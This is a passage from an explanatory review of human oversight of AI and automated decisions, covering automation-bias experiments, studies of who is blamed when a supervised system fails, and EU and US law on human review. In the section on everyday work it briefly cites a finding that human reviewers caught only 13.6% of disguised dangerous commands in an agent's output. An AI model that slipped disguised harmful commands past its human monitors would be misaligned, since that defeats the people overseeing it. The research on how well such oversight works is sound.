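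The cadets did use what they were told about their adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing tests. Reviewers should respond this way if the description is true. Schlicker's physicians also had a description of their system's accuracy, but that description became less accurate with every block.

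### Remedies and their results

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an effective reviewer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to prevent harm. Participants in these experiments could nearly always change the answer, and most seem to have tried. They mainly lacked the knowledge to tell when an answer was wrong, which may be why several popular remedies have achieved little.

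**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** Schlicker and colleagues tested whether answering first, which should make reviewers harder to sway, improves their performance. They randomly assigned half of their participants to classify each sound before seeing the advice, and this did not improve performance overall. In the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, these participants caught 52% of errors, while those who saw the advice first caught 65%. With 24 people in each group, this difference may be due to chance, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a large benefit. Both studies with low rates of harmful switching had people answer first, but that alone doesn't show that answering first kept the rates low. As the researchers point out, deciding first may still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time.

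Showing reviewers the system's reasons may not make up for their lack of knowledge. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. To help, an explanation would therefore have to make the answer easier to check, for example by pointing to the line in the bank record that the model relied on. This evidence weakens an assumption behind the US exemption for clinical software, which depends on letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation.

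Sterz and colleagues describe a more promising design in which the model offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it automatically; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. This design saves reviewers' attention for cases in which the model is uncertain, but reviewers can't catch errors the model makes with confidence.

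Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors as part of a payment scheme, but they relied on assumptions about how people would respond. Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment provides some direct evidence, since participants fixed more silent defects after feedback on their earlier solutions. Feedback is less effective if people misread it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into those likely and unlikely to respond to a drug. All the patients were equally responsive, but the physicians struggled to learn this even though the treatment results gave them enough information to do so. Reviewers probably learn more easily from a planted error that somebody later points out than from a pattern they have to work out alone.

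Dratsch has suggested that automation bias could be reduced by making users feel accountable for their decisions, showing them the probability of each output, and teaching them how the system reasons, according to the Radiological Society of North America. His experiment did not test these ideas. Beck and colleagues tested a related idea by offering half of their workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of base pay of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small and most workers could not expect to win it, but they may also have been unable to do much better by trying harder.

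Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it, 19 in each condition, but they were more serious under time pressure, when the average estimate in those cases was 28 points from the truth, compared with 19 points without the countdown. The experts also gave the AI's prediction more weight under time pressure. Lighter workloads may therefore make mistakes smaller without making them rarer, though 19 cases per condition is a small sample for either conclusion, and the pressure of a ten-second timer differs from that of a long queue of patients.

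Beck and colleagues found that reviewers object less often when objecting takes extra work. Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers let more errors through, which the paper presents as a warning to designers. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. With a very accurate model, making objections harder might even improve results, but reviewers would miss the rare errors they are there to catch.

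Workers who disliked AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also wrongly rejected more correct suggestions. They were more accurate overall in an experiment where most suggestions were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, such sceptical reviewers could easily be less accurate than those who like AI.

None of these measures would have alerted Schlicker's physicians that their model was failing. She and her colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers could detect this more easily, because they can monitor results across many patients while each doctor sees only a few. That would return part of the job of catching errors to the organisations that critics accuse of relying too much on the reviewer.

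### From the laboratory to daily work

Detection rates varied with the task. Reviewers caught about 80% of errors when they could compare the output directly with its source, but about 20% to 60% when they had to judge an image or sound, or apply a rule they did not fully understand. They caught 39% of silent defects in an agent's code, and Anthropic's figure for disguised dangerous commands was 13.6%. A deployer who knows only that its reviewers are qualified has little basis for assuming they will catch more than half of a model's errors.

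Reviewers would probably catch an even smaller share of a reliable system's errors. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch's later mammograms and in more than half of Beck's last seven tables, so participants were often reminded to be careful. Few organisations would use a model that was wrong so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers at work may also catch fewer errors because they get tired and have other things to do.

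Other differences could make real reviewers better at catching errors. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, while Schlicker's participants had only a recording and a few details. Someone whose decision affects a real patient presumably takes more care than a volunteer, and may have learned over months where a particular system tends to fail.

Evidence from ordinary practice is older and concerns simpler software. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a large study by Fenton and colleagues of mammography with computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas for the radiologist. Radiologists were less accurate with the software (AUC 0.871) than without it (0.919). The study was not an experiment, so centres that bought the software may have differed in other ways from those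 that did not.

They also cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, which found that such software raised the share of cancers detected by the least discriminating radiologists by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. A hospital that measured only the average effect would not have known that the software made its best reviewers worse.

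## Experiments on who is blamed when a supervised system fails

The accidents described so far differed in too many ways to show how much a reviewer's presence affects who is blamed. Vignette experiments can isolate this effect. Participants read a short account of a failure and rate how responsible each party was. Researchers randomly assign participants to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether a person was supervising the system, so any difference in average ratings comes from that detail or from chance.

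These experiments measure whom people blame, which doesn't settle who deserves blame, because most people may judge unfairly. The critics' fourth claim also holds only if blaming the reviewer spares the developer, but people can blame both.

### Drivers who must take over

For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 licensed drivers. Each read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time before it met a situation it could not handle and told its driver, Robyn, to take over at once. Robyn failed to do so and the car crashed. Robyn had been watching the road in one version, and in the others had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

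On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than Robyn, and the car about 65 points less. They thought a distracted Robyn was about 31 points less aware of the situation than an attentive one, and less able to avoid the crash. But they blamed the distracted Robyn about 10 points more, and did not shift any responsibility to the manufacturer. Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction or simply drifted off made no measurable difference.

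Beckers and colleagues argue that people should hold a driver responsible only to the extent that the driver could control the outcome. This argument is more persuasive for the daydreamer than for the driver who chose to read the news. Many participants explained their ratings by writing that Robyn had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected it to fail sometimes. However, about four in five participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, so they may not have known how hard it is to keep watching one.

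In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who monitored the driving, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver failed to swerve and the standby driver failed to step in, they blamed the person more than the machine.

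| Study | Participants in the comparison | Additional blame on the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short stories | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Stories in which either one or five pedestrians had to die | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Mock newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The fifth study had by far the best sample and found a gap in blame of under three points. People in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but such a small gap would probably change few verdicts.

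Another comparison by Awad and colleagues bears more directly on the developer. When a machine drove alone and failed to swerve, participants gave the car or its manufacturer an average blame rating of 75.6. When it made the same mistake with a person on standby, the rating fell to 59.5. Similarly, the rating was 68 with a second machine on standby and 57.2 with a person on standby. A human supervisor therefore reduced the blame on the car or its manufacturer by roughly a sixth to a fifth. The researchers did not repeat this comparison in their national sample, so the reduction may be smaller among the general public.

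### Avery's crash and bail experiments

Joseph Avery found a much larger imbalance in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. He had 30 people read 16 reports of crashes that happened after a car's AI had handed control to the driver. The reports varied in how often the driver normally got to drive, how difficult the situation was and how long after the handover the crash occurred. Participants marked each crash on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI". Two more groups of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers or with the company that created it.

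Avery also tested a scenario outside driving. An AI recommended bail of $40,000 for a young Black man charged with assault, when $5,000 was more usual. The judge was required to review the case independently but set bail at the same $40,000. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later suspected racial bias. In another version, a human expert made the recommendation.

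| Comparison | Average rating (0 = all the first party's fault, 100 = all the second's) |
|---|---|
| Driver and AI | 12.5 |
| Driver and the AI's developers | 12.5 |
| Driver and the company that created the AI | 15.4 |
| Judge and AI | 37.6 |
| Judge and human expert | 46.8 |

The drivers got most of the fault even in the reports most favourable to them. Another 35 people answered questions about blame, legal liability and several kinds of causation, and their answers hardly changed with the wording. But some of the drivers had been in control for half an hour or more when they crashed, and it is reasonable to blame those drivers.

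The bail results are better evidence of bias, because the judge did the same thing in both versions. Participants put more of the fault on the judge when the advice came from a machine. Avery suggests that people look for someone capable of moral judgement to blame, and do not see a machine that way. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the judge's at 63. Parties with higher ratings tended to get more blame, although the link was weak. Participants may also have been fair to the judge, since a human expert can share the guilt for bad advice but a program can't. The relevant comparison is then with the people who built the program. Avery offered that comparison only in the car crashes.

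Avery then gave half of another 80 participants an explanation of how handovers put the person who takes over at a disadvantage. That half's average rating was 49.4, an almost even split between judge and AI, compared with 38.3 for the other half. Some of the blame may therefore come from ignorance about how well people can supervise machines, which would also fit the results of Beckers and colleagues. However, the explanation bluntly said that handovers set people up to fail, and a more neutral instruction from a trial judge might have less effect.

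### A nurse in, on or out of the loop

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an anonymous conference abstract, reports an experiment based on a scenario in which an AI triage system wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority and the patient died. The 260 participants rated the responsibility of the AI, a nurse, the hospital IT staff who had designed the system, and the hospital board that had commissioned it. Depending on the version, the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions (in the loop), could step in when necessary (on the loop) or had no control once it was running (out of the loop).

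| Party | Effect of the nurse's role on the party's rating |
|---|---|
| AI system | Practically none |
| Nurse | Very large difference between having some control and having none |
| IT staff | Medium to large difference between the nurse having some control and having none |
| Board | Medium to large difference between the nurse having some control and having none |

Whether the nurse had to approve decisions or only monitored them made little difference to how much participants blamed her, the IT staff or the board, although lawmakers and scholars often treat that distinction as important. Presumably, the nurse got far more blame when she had some control, and the IT staff and board got more when she had none. If so, a reviewer shields the people who build and buy a system from some of the blame.

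In a second experiment, with 520 participants, the system either met or failed two design conditions: it had to respond to the considerations that people thought decisive, and somebody had to understand its abilities and limits. When the system failed these conditions, ratings of the IT staff and board changed, which the abstract describes as blame moving up the chain. These effects were statistically clear but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The nurse's rating stayed the same, so people noticed the bad design but did not excuse the nurse for it.

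### Radiologists before mock juries

Jurors may have to decide whether a doctor is liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown and his colleagues. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

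AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% of participants found the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed if the AI had flagged it, but only 50.0% did if the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer in the chest case, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. The radiologist's mistake was the same each time, so participants were judging it partly by the AI's result.

This doesn't quite fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because jurors were more lenient with the radiologist when the AI also failed. They were harshest when the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it. A radiologist who expects such verdicts has a reason to defer to the AI, which conflicts with the job of catching its errors.

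*If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, published by AuntMinnie, reports that jurors were more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong. AZmed reports that liability in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. In the economic model of De Chiara and colleagues, public accuracy figures gave developers a reason to improve their systems. In this experiment, accuracy figures also protected a reviewer who disagreed with the AI.

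A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, presented 282 mock jurors with a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist concluded there was none, and the patient received a blood thinner. Some jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 52.9% did when the radiologist had read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% reported for a radiologist who used no AI.

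The double reading led to the same wrong conclusion and the same injury, so jurors were rewarding visible effort, which is sensible if a double reading usually prevents mistakes. But in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's advice did not improve performance overall. A hospital that adopts double reading could therefore reduce its radiologists' legal risk more than it reduces the risk to patients.

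Participants in both studies judged whether the radiologist was liable, so the figures do not show how jurors would have divided the fault between the radiologist and the AI's developer.

### How responsible the overseers feel

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) asked the supervisors themselves about blame. The 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six actions, and an AI let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one. They had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they did.

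Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they knew less about the situation and had done less to cause the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available whenever a correct action existed. An employer may therefore have to choose between the safest arrangement and one in which the reviewer feels responsible.

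Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ measurably between the groups. A reviewer who feels less responsible does not necessarily hold the developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility may disappear. The paper's abstract also reports no change in the AI's rating, but its results include a difference between the group with one option and the group with six. The participants were novices and nobody could get hurt, so professional overseers might feel differently.

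The experiment also suggests that giving reviewers a useless second option is an easy way to make them feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

### When a reviewer deserves blame

A reviewer who had a real chance to prevent harm may deserve blame for failing to do so. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, the reviewer follows the system without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the reviewer knows about that evidence and follows the system anyway.

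They associate the weak form with negligence, as when a radiologist accepts an AI's "normal" without looking properly at the scan. In the strong form, the radiologist sees the tumour but decides that the machine must be right. Jovchevski and colleagues object to this because the radiologist has given up the judgement she had a duty to exercise. In one of their examples, from the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot missile crews followed their system's threat classification and hit friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had already noticed that some of the displays were wrong.

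Both forms require that the reviewer had access to contradictory evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. The clerk in the benefits office would therefore not be guilty of either form, because she cannot see the bank records and has two minutes per decision. The office that set up her job would be more to blame. Uber's operator is closer to weak automation bias because she could have seen the danger by watching the road.

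Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency even in experts. If few people could stay alert for a whole shift, we can infer little about a person from a lapse, and calling weak bias negligence is harder to defend. It may still be fair to blame someone who made the lapse worse, for example by watching television.

Most experiments on automation bias record only the reviewer's final answer, which doesn't show whether she missed the evidence or saw it and deferred to the system. More time might help a reviewer who missed it, but one who deferred needs a reason to trust her own judgement. The mock-jury results suggest that courts may be discouraging her from trusting it.

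### Whether blaming the reviewer spares the developer

The experiments support part of the critics' fourth claim. Awad and colleagues found that the machine's side got less blame when a person shared control, and the triage study suggests something similar. But blame is not a fixed quantity, so participants in the triage study could hold the designers more responsible for a bad system without holding the nurse less responsible. Avery's main scale could not have detected this, because assigning more fault to the driver automatically assigned less to the other party.

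Some courts, like Avery's scale, make people divide the blame. When a jury must assign percentages of fault, as in the Tesla verdict, a larger share for the driver means a smaller share for the company. The same opinions about who is to blame could therefore cost a developer more or less depending on the legal procedure.

None of these experiments tested whether a developer who escapes blame does less to fix its system. Awad and colleagues infer that it would, because juries that excuse manufacturers would put too little pressure on them to improve their cars. They point to the period before the 1960s, when American carmakers were largely free from liability for occupants' injuries because people blamed drivers for crashes. In their account, carmakers made cars safer in a crash only after the law forced them to.

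That history fits the claim, but it concerns ordinary cars, and Uber repaired its software long before its operator pleaded guilty. Researchers could test the claim more directly by asking participants to play the developer and choose how much to spend on accuracy. Some would know that a reviewer would take the blame for any harm, and others would know that they would take it themselves.

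## Laws that require a human reviewer, and laws that exempt systems which have one

Some laws require a person to review automated decisions. Others restrict only decisions in which no person takes part, so an organisation can avoid the restrictions by adding a reviewer. Either kind could encourage the complacency that critics describe, depending on what else the law requires of the developer.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

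Green (2021) collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of the algorithms governments use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* drew on this critique, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which was published in a journal in 2022. Twenty-three of the documents are laws or bills, and eight are policy guidance. The other ten concern risk scores for American criminal courts and a tool that helps child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Green sorted the documents by the principle each emphasised.

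| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Human discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive under which a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | A Washington State law on government use of facial recognition |

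The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Green found the documents through news stories, academic papers and searches for recent laws. Many of the laws are modeled on the GDPR, and the ten documents about American risk tools make up most of the second group.

His first conclusion, that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, rests mostly on data. He cites the research on automation bias and a study in which police in London judged face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often erred in the other direction, overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A judge may have relevant information that the score leaves out, so it can be hard to say whether an individual override is a mistake, but the racial gap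 is harder to defend.

"Cannot" is too strong, though. Green himself cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors, and in a later study by Beck and colleagues, workers caught about four-fifths of the errors they could check directly against a table. The evidence shows that reviewers are unreliable, and much more so on some tasks than on others.

Green's objection to the first group of policies is based mainly on their wording. If a law restricts only "solely" automated decisions, adding a nominal reviewer is enough to avoid it. Most high-stakes government tools already leave the final decision to a person, so these laws do not apply to them.

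Policies that call for "meaningful" involvement are meant to close this gap, but none defines the word precisely. Green found that they suggest three elements: the reviewer can overrule the system, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information. He objects that people often overrule systems wrongly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists after training.

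Under some guidance, a decision may also count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. But a careful reviewer of a system that is right 95% of the time should agree with it about 95% of the time, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish her from someone who approves everything. A deployer could also pass such a test by having reviewers overturn correct decisions. Green argues that if policymakers distrust a tool unless people override it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

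### From weak review to flawed tools

Green also concludes that these policies legitimise flawed tools and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability. This conclusion rests mostly on argument, which he supports with individual cases.

The Allegheny County department that runs the child welfare tool credited human intervention when it wrote that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects given workers' willingness to use their own discretion". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve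 sentencing.

Green's main example on accountability is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false face match. The vendors blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the technology.

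These cases are good evidence that officials and vendors cite the reviewer when they defend a tool, but weaker evidence that the reviewer changed the outcome. *Loomis* is the strongest evidence of such an effect because the court made discretion a condition of using the score, though nobody knows how the court would have ruled if it could not have relied on discretion. Green did not measure whether vendors corrected their systems more slowly, so his survey does not test the claim about developers' effort.

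He adds a moral argument that does not depend on how good reviewers are. If a tool violates people's rights, a reviewer who caught every error would only make it harder to argue for abolishing the tool. Anyone who thinks the tool is acceptable in principle will see that reviewer as a benefit.

### Testing the reviewer before using the tool

Green would require an agency to justify a high-stakes tool in a written report, and then win approval from the public or an elected body, before using it. He does not want governments to remove reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

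The report would first have to show that the tool is suitable. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the tool's role depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool has proved in rigorous, transparent tests. A trustworthy tool could make most decisions that need little judgement. People should decide alone if the tool is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research shows that the tool improves their decisions.

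The agency would then have to show that its reviewers can do their job. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find problems, then experiments with the officials who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would monitor how officials use it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required agencies to test reviewers in this way before deployment.

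Under the proposal, the benefits office would have measured the clerk's detection rate instead of assuming it, perhaps by planting known errors among her cases. Once the office knew that she caught only one in ten, it could not have presented her as an effective safeguard, and it would have had to demand a better model or go without one.

Green's example of the approval stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018. Federal and state agencies could instead publish their plans and respond to public comments, as US agencies already do with new regulations.

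Nobody has tested the whole scheme, and a busy council might approve reports with as little scrutiny as a busy clerk gives to decisions. Laboratory results may also overstate how well officials will perform after a year with a mostly reliable tool. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants, so a rule that keeps decisions with people until an agency justifies using an algorithm will sometimes delay an improvement.

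### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene, and can contest the decision.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer whether or not the review achieves anything. European data protection authorities saw this problem early. Their guidance, which Green quotes, says that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator adds that "rubber-stamping" a decision does not exempt it from Article 22. This guidance helps, but outsiders can rarely tell how much thought went into an approval.

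On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption for systems with a human reviewer in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision.

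The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender responsible for the decision would not know how the score worked, and the agency that did know would have no duty to explain it. After the judgment, a company that produces a decisive score can no longer avoid the rules on automated decisions merely because a person is involved later in the process.

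The SCHUFA judgment leaves open how strongly someone must rely on a score before Article 22 applies. A lender that weighs the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule. SCHUFA processed people's data itself, but a developer that only sells software to a benefits office, which then runs it on its own claimants, may have no duty under Article 22. This is because the GDPR puts most obligations on the organisation that decides how and why to process the data. Article 22 would then put pressure on the developer only through its customer.

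### What the AI Act asks of developers first

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes further than the GDPR because it regulates the system as well as the decision. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products or for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and public benefits.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
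|---|---|---|
| 9 | Developer | Remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks, then inform and where appropriate train deployers |
| 15 | Developer | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions |
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act |

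Article 14 describes human oversight as a way to deal especially with risks that remain after the developer has met the other requirements. The critics' central concern is that developers will leave faults in place because somebody will be watching. On paper, Article 14 rules this out when the developer could feasibly correct the fault by design.

The duty to state a system's accuracy may matter as much, since hidden accuracy was a main cause of neglect in De Chiara and colleagues' model. But developers report this figure themselves, and Epic's figures for its first sepsis model proved too high.

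Several parts of the Act could still let a developer rely on the reviewer instead of fixing flaws. The Act sets no numerical standard for "appropriate" accuracy. Article 9 requires the developer to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and a developer could count the reviewer as a safeguard again when making that judgment. For most of the listed purposes, the developer also assesses its own compliance. Boeing's own design instructions set out a similar order of steps, but Boeing did not follow it.

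Article 14 is more specific about reviewers than most of the policies Green surveyed. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Awareness is a weak remedy because the bias persists even after training.

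Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators will struggle to check whether a reviewer has these abilities. They can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but this is a poor guide to whether that person will catch an error. Green would demand a measured detection rate as evidence, but the Act does not require one.

### Objections to relying on oversight

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, criticised Article 14 while the Act was still a proposal. They argue that many systems produce too much output for people to check in full, so reviewers will have to work from samples, which seldom contain rare failures. For example, if one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 300 random outputs has about a 3% chance of seeing one. Even a reviewer who notices a dangerous output may react too slowly to prevent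 harm. Kretschmer and colleagues conclude that oversight is useful mainly for finding systematic faults, which requires someone to study many results together.

They also have doubts about the accuracy duty. A model gets worse as the world changes, and collecting new data and retraining it can be expensive. Society may gain from an update that costs the developer more than it earns. This reason for neglect is unrelated to reviewers, so a law that only improved oversight would not remove it.

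Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review makes little sense for many uses of general-purpose AI, such as language models that summarise police evidence. An officer can compare a narrow tool's risk score with information the tool did not have. But to find the mistakes in a whole analysis written by a language model, the officer has to work out the correct analysis, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save.

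That argument is persuasive when a summary leaves out something important, because the reviewer has to read the original to find the omission. It is less persuasive when checking is easier than writing, such as when each statement is linked to a line in the source. Relins and Birks's paper is an argument and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Relins and Birks also suggest how neglect could arise without anyone deciding to rely on the reviewer. To build a narrow tool, a developer has to define the task, gather examples and measure errors. Anyone can start using a general-purpose model by writing a prompt, so safety testing becomes optional. They want police forces to stop using such models operationally until there are methods for evaluating them on particular police tasks.

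### Exemptions under Article 6(3)

A system built for one of the listed purposes can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system can qualify under Article 6(3) if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify.

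The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) state that a developer cannot obtain this exemption simply by requiring human involvement, such as a person's approval of every output. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system whose purpose is on the list. The kind of involvement matters only as evidence of what the system does. For instance, if an official actually assesses an application from the beginning, that may help to show that the software which sorted the documents did only preparatory work.

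The draft also addresses developers who might split a system into harmless-looking parts. If the parts together materially influence a decision about someone, they count as one system. The same rule covers AI agents that work together.

Under these rules, the benefits office's model would almost certainly be high-risk with or without the clerk, because the list covers systems for reclaiming public benefits and the model profiles claimants. In the US, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review the advice is one of the conditions for exempting clinical software from regulation.

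The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept both duties but simplified registration.

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

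The same regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission notes in its draft that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The official reasons include delays in preparing the technical standards that developers need in order to comply.

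The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Older systems generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The general rule could give a developer a reason to put off a major repair, because a redesigned system would have to meet all the new requirements. How often that happens will depend on what regulators treat as a significant change. There is no record yet of how developers behave under the Act's order of duties, so the Act can't count as evidence for or against the critics.

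### Liability for the developer

Until the high-risk duties apply, much of the legal pressure on developers has to come from liability and contracts. A proposed EU directive would have helped people harmed by AI prove their claims, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025, and Bauer notes that nothing has replaced it.

The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers software, requires companies to disclose evidence, and lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes the victim just as much even if a third party also contributed to the harm. If a defective diagnostic system and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the manufacturer cannot reduce the patient's claim by blaming the doctor, though it may be able to recover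 some of the money from the doctor afterwards. Blaming the reviewer therefore protects the developer much less in such cases.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a household that gets a false demand for money would have to seek compensation under another law. A manufacturer might also argue that its system was not defective because it came with clear instructions to check the output.

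Kretschmer and colleagues would make liability the main way of regulating AI and divide it between developers and deployers. The split would depend on how often a system is deployed and on the source of the harm, such as the data or the training. They expect liability to make firms learn what went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach. That would directly reward firms for fixing flaws, provided victims can trace the harm to its source.

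Contracts could partly serve the same purpose. Bauer considers a provider that sells AI-produced work and promises that competent people stand behind it. The client cannot check this, but the provider can pledge to pay if the work fails. Because clients can't prove every failure, the pledge has to exceed the loss. If a client can prove half of all failures, for example, the pledge must be twice the loss to cover the client's losses on average. Many courts refuse to enforce payments far above the actual loss, so the law on penalty clauses may prevent the most convincing promises. Bauer's results come from a formal model, and he knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human expertise as a reason to enforce a larger payment.

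### Distrust of reviewers, and review as a right

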